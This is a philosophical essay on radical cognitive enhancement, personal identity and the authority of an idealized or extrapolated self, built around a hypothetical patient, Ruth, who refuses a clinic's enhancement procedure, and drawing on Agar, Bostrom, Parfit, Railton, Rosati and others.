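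Another of Agar's examples suggests that changed values worry him more than lost memories. He illustrates transformative change with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The people who wake up have all their old memories, but they hold the aliens' values and try to convert everyone else. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Romans facing early Christians and white southerners facing the civil rights movement also saw a change of values as a threat to everything they held dear, but their alarm did not show that the new values were worse.

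Agar's argument does not require the new values to be worse, however. He says in the letter that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, meaning radically enhanced, or about being a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it imprudent for him to become either. Relying on a person's own values makes the argument easier to defend, but gives it little force against someone whose chief ambition is to leave human limits behind.

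### Speculation, slow change and the alternative of death

Agar wrote that sustaining identity for two hundred years "just doesn't seem part of the design specification" of normal human memory. The reviewer calls this speculative psychology with little evidence, and speculates in turn that enhancement might strengthen the bonds between memories over long periods. He also complains that Agar relies on science fiction, which may be engaging but cannot make a moral argument compelling. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, had already answered a similar argument by Walter Glannon, who doubted that memories and plans could sustain a person's identity for two centuries. Bostrom noted that old people often remember their early adulthood well and that some projects could take hundreds of years. If the enhancements included better memory, the worry about forgetting would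 disappear.

Better storage would not resolve the worry about indifference, because Ruth's successor could own a perfect recording of every dinner Ruth had with her friends and never want to watch it. Turner and Schneider (2020) draw a related distinction in *Could You Merge With AI?* when they discuss lifelogs, devices that record a person's experiences from her own point of view. On a theory that bases identity on psychological continuity, a lifelog could strengthen identity by bringing back memories that would otherwise be lost. It is less clear that a lifelog helps on a narrative theory, which requires the person to interpret her own life, because a device that arranges her past into a story may leave her less to interpret.

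The reviewer is right about the evidence, though. Nobody has undergone radical enhancement, so there are no cases to study. Reagan's case is real, but Agar's explanation of what Reagan forgot is a guess, and Alzheimer's disease removes mental resources while enhancement adds them. Everyday experience gives the third premise modest support, since people do forget what seems trivial to them, and what seems trivial depends partly on what they can do. That may be enough for a claim about risk. But almost any choice carries some possible harm, and Ruth can't tell from the argument how likely this harm is.

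In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Danaher asks why radical enhancement could not be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the last. Agar replies that a slow change is less frightening than an abrupt one but can still be worth resisting. Dementia, for example, is worth preventing even when it comes on gradually.

This is a good reason to think Ruth would lose things she values, but a much weaker one to think she would become a numerically different person. We usually regard a woman with slowly advancing dementia as the same person throughout, which is partly why we think of the illness as her misfortune. The comparison also assumes that enhancement, like dementia, involves a loss. Agar has to show that separately, and his evidence is the indifference he expects the enhanced person to feel toward Austen, a spouse or an old friend.

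Danaher's most serious complaint is that Agar compares enhancement with a rather idealized human adulthood, when the real alternative might be death. A dying person could reasonably accept even a small chance of surviving as a posthuman. Agar agrees, since it makes sense to jump from a car that is speeding toward a cliff even though the jump may kill you. He would still prefer to survive with moderate enhancements, and he says that this particular argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension, despite the doubts in his book about two-hundred-year memories. Ruth is not dying, so the procedure would risk her survival without saving her from imminent death.

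### Whether the successor is still Ruth

DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, thinks an enhanced person is clearly still numerically the same person. On the biological view he favors, the same organism lives on. On psychological views, he says, she will remember her earlier life and probably keep most of her intentions and attitudes. Enhancement may change her narrative identity, which is her sense of who she is, including her central values and the story she tells about her life. DeGrazia suspects that many people confuse numerical and narrative identity, and so object to a change in narrative identity as if it were a death.

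DeGrazia's warning applies to anyone who concludes from Anaplian's detachment that she has died. His reassurance is less helpful to Ruth because his examples are mild, such as an academic who wants a better memory and a couple of hours less sleep. Agar claims that a much greater change would disturb the memories and attitudes that DeGrazia expects to last. DeGrazia sees no obvious wrong in changing even a core trait if the person autonomously agrees, but Ruth has not agreed.

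Bostrom allows that it is less clear whether a person would survive radical changes to thought and feeling than whether she would survive a longer life. He says the case for survival is strongest when the changes are gradual and add new capacities without sacrificing old ones, which she can still use from time to time. The case is also stronger if she freely and competently chooses each step, keeps her memories and many of her relationships and basic desires, and can fit the process into her understanding of her life. He doesn't regard all of these conditions as necessary, and he warns against holding technology to a stricter standard than emigration or religious conversion.

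Ruth's successor would fall short on several of these conditions, since she would care little about Ruth's friends, and if the clinic ignored Ruth's refusal, Ruth would not have chosen the steps. Another of Bostrom's points applies even if Ruth would survive the procedure. He concedes that someone's deepest commitments can make it bad for him to become posthuman, as when a man is devoted to his wife's wishes and she very much wants him to stay as he is. In a footnote, Bostrom extends this to commitments that people make to themselves, including "a firm and well-considered desire not to become posthuman". So one of the best-known advocates of radical enhancement accepts that a refusal like Ruth's could be part of what makes the procedure bad for her.

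Max More, another advocate, disagrees with Agar about the importance of memory. In Strategic Philosophy's *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), which comes from his 1995 dissertation, he argues that memories of past experiences contribute little to psychological connectedness and that values form the core of most people's identity. He also thinks that gaining an ability need not weaken connectedness, because connectedness depends on how many of the earlier self's characteristics the later self still has, and someone who learns to play the violin has lost none of hers. But he accepts that a sudden, drastic improvement can replace a person as surely as a massive stroke can.

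To test these ideas, More uses an operation imagined by the philosopher Raymond Martin. It would instantly turn you into the person you most want to be, but the greater the improvement, the more of your memory you would lose. Martin thought most people would accept, and he took this to show that they care more about fulfillment than about continuing to exist. In reply, More argues that most of them would continue to exist. People choose an ideal self by their own values, so the ideal self will share those values, and the loss of memory matters little by comparison. This argument works only for a self that the person would choose. Ruth did not choose her successor as an ideal, and if the successor's values differ greatly from hers, More's own view suggests that much of Ruth's identity would be gone even if the successor remembered everything.

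More also thinks that Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness is too generous, since a person could have 40% of her characteristics replaced every day and still meet it. He doubts that anyone could change that fast without disintegrating, unless her core values were mostly untouched. He proposes that a person continues only as long as she can integrate changes before more arrive. On this test, even a staged procedure might destroy Ruth if the stages came too quickly. The test sets no definite limit, and More thinks it would be unrealistic to expect one.

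Walker (2008) argues in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* that who can consent to radical enhancement depends on whether the person survives it. He starts from Aristotle's remark that you cannot wish for your friend to become a god for his own sake, because he would have to remain a man to enjoy the benefit. If becoming posthuman likewise ended one person and began another, nobody could claim it as a right over her own body, since "my right ends where I end". An adult volunteer would be agreeing to die and supply the material for a new person, who had not consented and for whom she could not consent.

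Walker hopes to avoid this conclusion. He suggests that we might survive becoming posthuman if it happened as slowly as growing up. People could then claim a right to many small enhancements but not to an overnight one. He also wonders whether speed matters at all. He imagines islanders whose babies turn into fluent adults overnight at two days old, and asks whether the islanders would be wrong to consider each adult the same individual as the baby. He presents these ideas as possibilities for further work.

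Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. She argues that an enhancement that removes one of your essential properties would be "tantamount to suicide", because someone else would enjoy the benefits. Her main target in *Future Minds* (Schneider 2008) is patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of information in their brain. Suppose Parfit's scanning machine destroyed your brain and built a copy of you on another planet. If it had left you alive, the copy would plainly not have been you, and Schneider thinks your death cannot make it you. She then imagines doctors who replace your neurons with silicon, 1% at a visit. You seem to survive the first visit, but the end result, like the copy, is made entirely of new matter, and it seems absurd that you would cease to exist at any particular percentage. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

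Schneider's argument about the copy relies on the rule, which Bernard Williams defended, that whether someone is me cannot depend on what happens to anybody else. Her argument about percentages is weaker, since a patternist could say, as Parfit did about the Combined Spectrum, that the question has no answer in the middle cases. In a later chapter, Turner and Schneider respond to the disagreement among philosophers by recommending "metaphysical humility". They propose that sellers of brain enhancements should have to disclose the controversy over identity, much as drug companies must disclose medical risks. Ruth's clinic would then have to tell her that experts disagree about whether she would still exist afterwards.

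### Weir's dilemma

Agar's case depends on what a person happens to value. In *The Logical Inconsistency of Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) criticizes objections to radical enhancement that rest on debatable value judgments. He argues instead that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, hold two conflicting beliefs. He sets out this argument most fully in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* and directs it mainly at plans to replace the brain with artificial parts or upload the mind to a computer.

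People usually want a posthuman future because they would escape death and enjoy a far better life. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is written in the voice of a reader's possible future self, who describes how marvelous that life is. The appeal depends on the reader caring whether she will be the one living it. Weir follows Parfit in holding that this kind of concern makes sense only if there is a deep fact about identity, beyond mental and physical continuity. But transhumanists usually explain why uploading would work by saying that you survive if your memories, values and other patterns of information survive, which denies that there is any such fact.

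Transhumanists could keep this shallow view of identity and insist that survival matters anyway. Ernest Sosa offers the analogy of someone who values cubes and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces. She should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir answers with the example of a collector who prizes amethyst because he believes it prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can sensibly lose interest. Weir thinks we are like the amethyst collector, because the shallow view replaces our ordinary idea of survival instead of analyzing it.

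However, I may value my future because I want to finish my book and see my children grow up, and neither reason obviously depends on a deep fact. People who value survival for such reasons seem more like the cube collector. Weir allows that continuity might have some value of its own, but he expects this value to be fairly small and to shrink as continuity weakens. Anyone who cares about continuity would then have reason to prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible.

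The other option is to accept the deep view and argue that people would survive uploading anyway. David Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, then another 1%, and so on. You would surely survive the first step, since otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing you, and each later step is much like it. Weir replies that he could also survive having 1% of his brain replaced with Lego, but not 90%. Unlike Lego, the silicon would preserve the brain's functions, but that helps only if preserving the functions preserves the person, which the argument was meant to prove. Weir doesn't expect a superintelligent machine to settle the matter either. If identity is a further fact, it can't be computed from physical and psychological data, so the cautious course is again to change as little as possible.

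Transhumanists could instead give up the idea that radical enhancement preserves identity, as James Hughes argued in 2013 that they should. Bostrom once remarked that we can value things other than ourselves. Weir grants that giving up the idea avoids the dilemma, but doubts that many people would want a future that contains only their replicas. Someone who wanted such a future because it continued her psychology would still have reason to choose modest changes.

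Weir's conclusion is therefore close to Agar's preference for moderate enhancement, though Weir argues from the nature of the self and Agar from the worth of human experiences. Weir's argument depends on Parfit's inference that identity is unimportant because the self is shallow, which many philosophers reject. *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025) raises a difficulty that does not depend on that inference. If a living animal constitutes each person, then rebuilding the person out of inorganic parts could kill the animal. The article adds that this death would not be just a side effect, because nobody can intend to rebuild a person in this way without intending to take the animal apart.

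### What carries over to a modelled self

These arguments give Ruth stronger grounds for doubting that her successor would share her values than for believing that she would cease to exist. On most of the theories, she would survive a slow procedure that left her brain alive, although she might then find her old reasons for refusing quaint. Replacing her brain would make it uncertain whether she survived. Neither conclusion makes the procedure wrong for everybody, but both give Ruth reasons to refuse that do not depend on a factual mistake.

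The argument from memory does not apply in the same way to the extrapolated self in the clinic's computer. The staff can run a prediction without affecting Ruth's memories or risking her life. If the prediction is wrong about her past, they can correct it by giving the model better information.

The third premise does carry over, because it concerns how greater abilities change a sense of what matters. Suppose the model describes Ruth as she would be with a vastly greater intellect. If Agar is right about Anaplian, the enhanced Ruth might accept the procedure mainly because human work and friendships had come to seem trivial to her. Her acceptance would then result from the very change that the actual Ruth is refusing, so offering it to the actual Ruth as a reason to go through with the change would be circular. A model of Ruth with ordinary human abilities, after a year of reading and reflection,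 would be much less open to this suspicion. The clinic could run both models, and if only the vastly enhanced Ruth accepted, the staff would have good reason to suspect that her new abilities had changed what she cared about.

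## Agar's comparison with growing up

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, answered the worry that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person and so be bad for the person who existed before. They compared enhancement with growing up, which enormously increases children's mental ability and changes their minds profoundly. We don't think this is bad for children, and adults might also do well to keep growing intellectually, even if they end up as rather different kinds of people.

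At seven, Ruth may have cared most about climbing trees and a best friend whose surname she has forgotten. She is glad to have grown up, and she doesn't think anyone wronged the seven-year-old. Perhaps her attachment to her present work and friends is similar, and she would be just as glad to have outgrown it.

Agar admits there is "something a bit tragic about growing up", but he thinks the gain is worth the loss. He gives two reasons for doubting that a second transition would be like the first. First, children acquire their abilities slowly, through practice and effort, whereas an implant that took over the brain's mathematical work would supply the ability almost at once. This reason has limited weight, since he also thinks a slow change can be worth resisting. His second reason depends on what adulthood is for.

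### A stage with no higher authority

Agar defines adulthood by its role in a life, because he thinks it would be speciesist to define it by a list of typical human characteristics. In a passage Danaher quotes on Philosophical Disquisitions, he describes adulthood as the stage at which someone has the physical, cognitive and emotional resources to make "final and decisive plans" for her life. He holds that there should be "no higher authority" on her basic values and interests. In his account, childhood prepares for adulthood, and a child's wishes about the direction of her life lack authority simply because she is a child.

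Agar says that responsible parents won't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, even if she argues for it persuasively, because the adult she will become is likely to know better and may reject the choice. The parents are protecting the interests of someone who does not exist yet. They can do this fairly well because they have grown up themselves.

An adult awaiting radical enhancement would be in the child's position again, but without parents to guide them. Suppose that Ruth's colleague Tom has booked the procedure for next spring and is deciding whether to start a ten-year research project. He knows that a far more capable self will soon look back on his decision, but nobody can tell him what that self will care about. Agar thinks this uncertainty would weaken a person's present commitments.

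Danaher replies that once one person has gone through the procedure, she can guide the next. That doesn't help the first patient, and it helps later ones only if enhanced people care about similar things. Agar doubts that they would, and predicts that even a couple who enhanced together would probably develop in very different directions. Ben Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, objects that Agar gives no positive reason to expect this. Two music lovers might move on from Bach to something much more complex, but they would probably both still love music.

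Tom might also never finish the process. If his successor found that still more intelligence would be better, he would book another procedure, and so might the self after that. Each self would be waiting for a wiser one, and none could make final plans. Danaher calls this perpetual childhood. Agar's example is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's goal of filling the cosmos with our intelligence, which would keep people waiting for a very long time. A treatment that stopped aging would make the problem worse, because old age would no longer end the process.

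Davies compares endless enhancement to an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the farther you walk. Someone who always goes on to the next stretch never sits down to enjoy any of them. Most people would eventually settle for a spot, although they know the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Agar answers that it is better to settle at human adulthood than at an arbitrary later stage, because we don't now regard adulthood as just another stage of development. Davies replies that some long period of settled values seems valuable, but that it need not come at the stage where humans now have it.

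Davies's reply seems right. The danger of perpetual childhood is a reason to stop somewhere, and Ruth can reasonably stop where she is. That danger doesn't show that Tom would be foolish to go further, provided he can stop later.

### Expecting to be enhanced

In his letter to Danaher, Agar makes a claim that applies directly to Ruth. Most children want to grow up and are excited about doing what their parents do, so he thinks it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will know, and likewise for adults who expect to undergo radical cognitive enhancement. But adults who do not expect it can reject the authority of "some putative cognitively enhanced judge" who would call their love for a spouse or for Jane Austen's novels worthless.

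On this view, Tom should plan with his successor in mind, while Ruth can dismiss the extrapolated self in the clinic's model as the kind of judge Agar describes. The two colleagues could have equal abilities, very similar friends and the same predicted yes from the model, and differ only in what they expect to happen.

Agar seems to count an expectation only if it comes from the person's own plans, since he writes about children who want to grow up and who could resolve not to. He can hardly mean that a confident prediction is enough, because the clinic could then give Ruth's successor authority just by announcing that it will enhance Ruth on Friday whether she agrees or not. Ruth would then expect to be enhanced, and she would have to start judging her own refusal by her successor's standards.

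If so, the claim protects Ruth, but it doesn't help someone who is undecided, because either choice is likely to be judged favorably. Her later self would judge a decision to enhance and may well approve of it, while a refusal would be judged by her present values, which support refusing.

Agar may also be asking too much of Tom. He seems to want Tom to give later values that he now rejects more weight than his present ones, while Parfit would not have asked him to give them even equal weight. Agar's position is easier to accept where the successor simply has more information. Tom would be sensible not to sign a thirty-year contract that his successor will probably want to break, but he doesn't have to treat his friends as boring now just because his successor will find them so.

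### The child who refuses to grow up

Danaher objects that Agar comes close to winning the argument by definition, though he calls this a fairly minor point. If adulthood is the stage at which nobody has higher authority over a person's values, and ordinary humans are adults, then no enhanced self can overrule them. Danaher also finds it unclear whether the definition rests on what adults can do or on the authority they are supposed to have. He doubts that one period of a person's life should generally have authority over another.

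Agar replies that the definition rests on rational capacities, and that having them gives a person authority over their own life. Adults can have these capacities and still choose badly, because people often fail to use them. This reply makes the definition less circular, but it creates another difficulty. Ruth's successor would have the same capacities to a much greater degree, so one might expect her to have more authority too.

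Agar's remarks about children make the difficulty worse. He grants that a child could escape the authority of her future adult self by resolving not to grow up, and he relies on most children wanting to grow up. Elsewhere he imagines a "Peter Pan" pill that would freeze someone in childhood, and he thinks it would be unwise to take it. Suppose that Ruth, at eight, had resolved to take this pill and had not changed her mind for a year. Her parents would still have locked it away, and they would have been right to. On Agar's definition, a child's wish about the direction of her life has no authority, and a wish never to grow up is surely such a wish. But if Ruth at eight could not escape her adult self's authority by refusing to become her, it is unclear why the adult Ruth should be able to escape an enhanced self's authority in that way.

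The clinic could argue that the comparison with childhood supports its position, because the more capable self always prevails. Adult Ruth knows more and reasons better than she did at eight, so her view counts for more than the child's. Her extrapolated self knows more and reasons better still, so its view should count for more than hers.

Another explanation is that a person may decide for herself once she is capable enough to run her own life. The eight-year-old's parents may overrule her because she has not reached this threshold, whereas the adult Ruth has, so she decides for herself even if someone else is far more capable.

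The way we treat adults fits the threshold view better. Parents lose the right to run their daughter's life when she grows up, even if they are cleverer than she will ever be. A patient may refuse an operation that a much more knowledgeable surgeon recommends. The clinic's principle also leads to a regress like the one Agar fears. If greater capacity always brought authority, an extrapolated Ruth with twice her knowledge would have to yield to one with four times as much, and no version of her would have the final say unless there were a most capable one.

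Our habits in these examples may be a poor guide to dealing with someone far more capable, because no ordinary adult has ever met anyone who exceeded her as far as she exceeds an eight-year-old. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares rule by the wise with interfering in people's lives for their own good, suggests that taking charge of someone is plausibly justified when her competence is low enough and the person taking charge would do enough better. This may be part of why adults may govern children. Ruth's extrapolated self might do far better than she would, but her competence is not low by any ordinary standard. To justify overruling her, the clinic would need to argue that ordinary competence counts as low when the gap is large enough.

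### Enough capacity for what?

The threshold view needs an account of which capacities matter, or the clinic could place the line wherever it liked. Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that a competent person has two rights, which rest on different capacities. The first right is the power to give and refuse permission, and anyone who can value things, that is, treat them as worthwhile and as a source of reasons, has it. A typical eight-year-old can therefore buy a toy with her pocket money or agree to a hug. The second right is a claim against others overruling her for her own good. To have it, she needs the more demanding capacity to be responsible for her decisions, including the risks she takes on.

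In the case of the Peter Pan pill, this account explains why the parents may step in. The child values her tree house and means what she says, but she can't take responsibility for giving up an adult life that she barely understands. Adult Ruth can explain the clinic's offer and accept the consequences of turning it down. More intelligence might help her choose well, but she doesn't need it to be responsible for her choice.

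The clinic might answer that the threshold should be higher when more is at stake. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock have defended such a standard in medicine, under which a patient needs greater decision-making ability when her choice is likely to harm her more. If refusing enhancement means losing an immensely better life, perhaps no human is competent to refuse.

Bromwich and Millum object that danger and difficulty are different things. Someone who can juggle three balls but not four will keep dropping the four, however safe or dangerous it is to drop them. They describe a woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis and understands that surgery will probably save her life. A clinician using a standard based on risk could judge her competent to agree to surgery but not to refuse it, since agreeing is safe and refusing is very dangerous. They ask in what sense such a patient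 can make a decision at all. Ruth would have the same complaint if the clinic had been ready to accept her yes but treated her no as a sign of incompetence.

This is one of the harder decisions, though, because Ruth cannot know what it would be like to think at that level. But if her ignorance makes her incompetent to refuse, it makes her equally incompetent to accept. The staff have human minds too, so they are hardly better placed to decide for her. They could defer to the extrapolated self, but they could not check any of its reasons that went beyond human understanding.

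The threshold view therefore gives good grounds for letting Ruth decide what happens to her, but it does not show that she decides correctly. Someone may be entitled to turn down a job in another city and still be making a mistake. The extrapolated self might likewise know better than Ruth what would be good for her, so she needs a reason to think that her current life is worth keeping even if a better one is available.

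### Keeping what is already valuable

G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher, defended a bias in favor of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. To illustrate this bias, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material and later realized that he could destroy the statue and use the material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*, because agreeing to the exchange would mean caring only about the amount of beauty and not about this statue.

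Cohen called this particular value. He distinguished it from personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress even though she could buy a finer one, because the new dress would have no part in her history. Cohen thought both kinds of value give us reasons to preserve human beings much as they are, faults included. He doubted he would want to remove all our bad features, even if genetic manipulation could eliminate envy.

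Pugh and colleagues do not think this is a general case against enhancement. Cohen held that justice always outweighs the bias, and that a large enough gain can too, although we should still regret what we lose. Some changes also respect what is already there. All Souls College in Oxford could install electricity and remain the same college in the sense that mattered to Cohen. A modern glass tower in its main quad would damage its character, even if the builders took a century to finish it. Pugh and colleagues call the respectful kind of change organic and link it to continuity of form, function and shared history, but they concede that the idea is hard to make precise.

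It also distinguishes improving something from replacing it. In one example, Charles takes a drug to reduce his pathological envy because it is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. He is improving himself to save something he values, whereas a man who leaves his wife for someone more charming is replacing her. Ruth's procedure might improve her intellect, but it would not improve her friendships, because her successor would care little about her friends. Perhaps the successor would find better ones, but companionship with one person is not interchangeable with companionship with another, and as Davies points out, anyone willing to drop her friends for the promise of better ones was never sincere about the friendship.

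Davies also thinks that Agar puts too much weight on whether a value is typically human. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is a human value, but she has reason to resist the change because her present values matter so much to her. Ruth can appeal to her friendships in the same way without claiming that everyone should remain human.

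Pugh and colleagues consider a version of Cohen's argument in which an outside agency forces an improvement on someone who values her own features. They think the objection is limited, because liberal defenders of enhancement normally defend people who choose it. But Ruth would have this same objection if the clinic overrode her refusal.

Cohen's reason alone does not distinguish Ruth from the child with the Peter Pan pill, who also values what she has, including a tree house and a best friend. An anonymous reviewer put a similar problem to Davies, who answered on Agar's behalf that reaching a stage of mature and fairly settled interests is worth the sacrifice. Because Ruth has already reached that stage, it is reasonable for the child to give up more than Ruth should, but this does not show that no gain could justify the sacrifice for Ruth. Davies notes that the worry about changed values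 arises only with very powerful enhancements, whose benefits may be great enough to outweigh it.

Ruth therefore has some reason to ask how her extrapolated self decided to say yes. If it valued her friends only for companionship that better friends could also provide, it missed what she values about them. She would have more reason to reconsider if it gave those particular friendships as much weight as she does and still judged the gain worth the loss.

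## Whether an ideal adviser must be the same person

The staff at Ruth's clinic asked their model what a better-informed Ruth would choose. They could instead have asked what a better-informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to choose, and the answer might have been different. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton based an account of what is good for a person on the second kind of question.

According to Railton, Ruth's good is whatever she would want herself to want, or to pursue, if she considered her present situation with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances. This imagined Ruth also makes no errors in reasoning and always chooses effective means to her ends. Railton calls the actual person A and the improved version A+. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a Metapsychology review of his essays, quotes the question he puts to A+, "what he would want his nonidealized self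 A to want".

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, so he would want the ailing Lonnie to want them. On Railton's analysis, this makes clear liquids good for Lonnie, although he does not want them. What the fully informed Lonnie would like to drink himself makes no difference.

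Railton needs this indirect question because knowledge changes what a person needs. crazy88 and Muehlhauser give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and so doesn't want to look them up. Knowledge can also change what a person enjoys. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an adviser who has tasted many fine wines and wants an expensive bottle for himself. He doesn't want his actual self to want it, because someone with an untrained palate wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price.

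Ruth's adviser could therefore want enhancement for itself but not for Ruth. It might long to do mathematics that no human can follow, and still see how much Ruth would lose if she stopped caring about her friends. On Railton's account, enhancement would then not be good for Ruth. Even if the clinic's prediction is accurate, it might describe only what the extrapolated self would choose for itself, and the staff could not learn from that what is good for Ruth.

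The comparison with wine is limited, however, because the clinic is offering to change what Ruth can enjoy. An expensive bottle would be wasted on her present palate, but once enhanced, she would enjoy what her adviser enjoys. The adviser has to decide whether to go by what Ruth cares about now or what she would care about afterwards, and Railton's definition does not specify which.

Shemmer thinks the account has a general gap, because the adviser needs some standard for getting from what it wants for itself to what it should want for Ruth. If John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, this shows what would suit John, not what is good for the neighbor. An adviser might also want leisure for itself and hard work for Ruth, which we would attribute to malice. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means aiming at someone's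 well-being, which the account is supposed to define.

According to Shemmer, defenders of the account need the adviser and Ruth to be in some sense the same person because they hope that a person will feel goodwill toward another version of herself. If identity is needed only to make the adviser care about Ruth, a stranger who cared about her just as much might do equally well.

### Why an informed self should count

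The philosopher David Enoch questions why anyone who thinks that desires make things good for people should consult an improved self. He draws an analogy with a watch, whose battery we charge because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with a flat battery, and we would lose this reason to charge it. Similarly, Enoch argues, improving a person's information makes sense if her desires help us discover what is good for her, but not if they make it good. In the second case, her actual desires would be the natural ones to use, although they sometimes lead to absurd conclusions.

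Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that better information ensures that a person's desire is for what she would actually get. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart because she doesn't know that they are incompatible and imagines a different marriage from the one they would have. Sobel also describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. They have good reasons for each precaution, even though none of them knows beforehand which flavor ought to win.

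Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply explains simple cases well, such as Fred's request for the wrong box. Ruth's case is harder because the testers cleanse the taster's palate without replacing it, whereas the clinic might have to give Ruth something close to a superhuman intellect to show her accurately what life with one is like. That would change the person judging as well as the experience she is judging. Ruth also knows her present life very well, so her desire to keep it is already a desire for that life as it really is, but she lacks an accurate idea of the alternative.

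### Rosati's objections

In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that a fully informed adviser may not provide this connection. To know everything about Ruth's options, the adviser must know what each would feel like, which may require emotional capacities that Ruth lacks. An adviser with those capacities may care about different things than Ruth does.

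Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathize with the friends to understand how uncomfortable she makes them. But if she has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. Zhuang raises a similar problem about David, who has no feeling for music but whose fully informed self has become a fan. That self's enthusiasm does not seem to give David a reason to go to a festival he wouldn't enjoy.

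A person sometimes has reason to listen to an adviser whose feelings she does not share. The tactless woman may want to keep her friends, and her adviser can tell her she is losing them. David might come to like music if he heard more of it. Sobel defends the parent's plea to "try it, you might like it" because it appeals to what would please the child. These replies work less well for Ruth, because her adviser would be recommending a change in what pleases her, not just a new experience.

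Rosati considered the objection that a fully informed person would be "not really her", but she did not think the adviser had to be the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, she thought we could give authority to the adviser's reactions as long as its standpoint addressed the concerns that made us look for a wider view. If Ruth wonders whether a more powerful mind would make her lonely, an adviser who knows the answer addresses her concern, whoever the adviser is. Rosati also warned that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that we could not rule out her acquiring repugnant traits.

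She also objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. A timid man may admire courage although most of his motives lead him away from it. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's present motivation. If so, an account that starts from Ruth's motives must include her ideal of being a loyal friend, even on days when she would rather stay at home.

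Beaulieu also argues, less convincingly, that the changes that come with being fully informed are beneficial and so do not deprive the adviser of authority. If the adviser's wishes define what benefits Ruth, we cannot show that the adviser is trustworthy by calling the changes that produced it beneficial, unless we have some other reason to call them that. The timid man could give one, since he already admires courage, but Ruth does not admire people who care little about their friends.

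Rosati's other main objection is that no single adviser could appreciate all the lives a person might lead. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream can taste both and remain much the same. But as Norlin explains, someone choosing between a lifetime of being attentive to other people's feelings and a lifetime of being stubbornly blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally, each life can be fully appreciated only by a particular sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change its character so easily that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

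Sobel had made a similar criticism. He doubted that anyone could know what all of her possible first kisses would be like, because someone who has experienced many of them can no longer experience one as a person who has never been kissed. In an earlier article, which crazy88 and Muehlhauser summarize, he considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and then gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life from such a different perspective may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the adviser insane.

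He also feared that an adviser used to near perfection might decide that its ordinary self would be better off dead. People might feel the same about their own lives after an accident that severely damaged their minds, even if those lives still had much to offer. An extrapolated Ruth could likewise recommend enhancement because the actual Ruth's life seems poor compared with her own. Her recommendation would then show how far the actual Ruth falls short of her, not that the actual Ruth has a bad life.

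Instead of a single adviser, crazy88 and Muehlhauser suggest a parliament of simulated versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. No member would need to have lived every life, but members could misjudge the lives they had not lived. If most paths led to madness, a randomly selected parliament would also be mostly insane.

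Norlin thinks Rosati has shown the idea of an ideal adviser to be troublesome but not impossible. He points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require all the information there is. Rosati might accept an account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This change would matter at the clinic because it would exclude an adviser with a superhuman intellect but could allow a Ruth who had spent a year reading and reflecting.

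### Advice that Ruth could accept

Shemmer tries to repair Railton's account by limiting what the adviser may reasonably want. He considers a man who dislikes bitter lemonade and is about to drink some because he thinks it is gin. The man's adviser presumably wants him not to desire the drink. But if the man lost that desire while still believing the glass held gin, the change would be inexplicable, and a reasonable adviser would not normally want that for him.

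The adviser could instead imagine that the man has all of its information. But then he would be just like the adviser, and the account could no longer distinguish what is good for him from what is good for the adviser. It would make more sense for the adviser to imagine telling the man what it wants him to want, but it would still need a standard for deciding which wants to pass on. Shemmer concludes that the adviser should want something for the man only if it could justify this to him, or to someone he could reasonably trust. Shemmer thinks advice without such a justification becomes an imposition.

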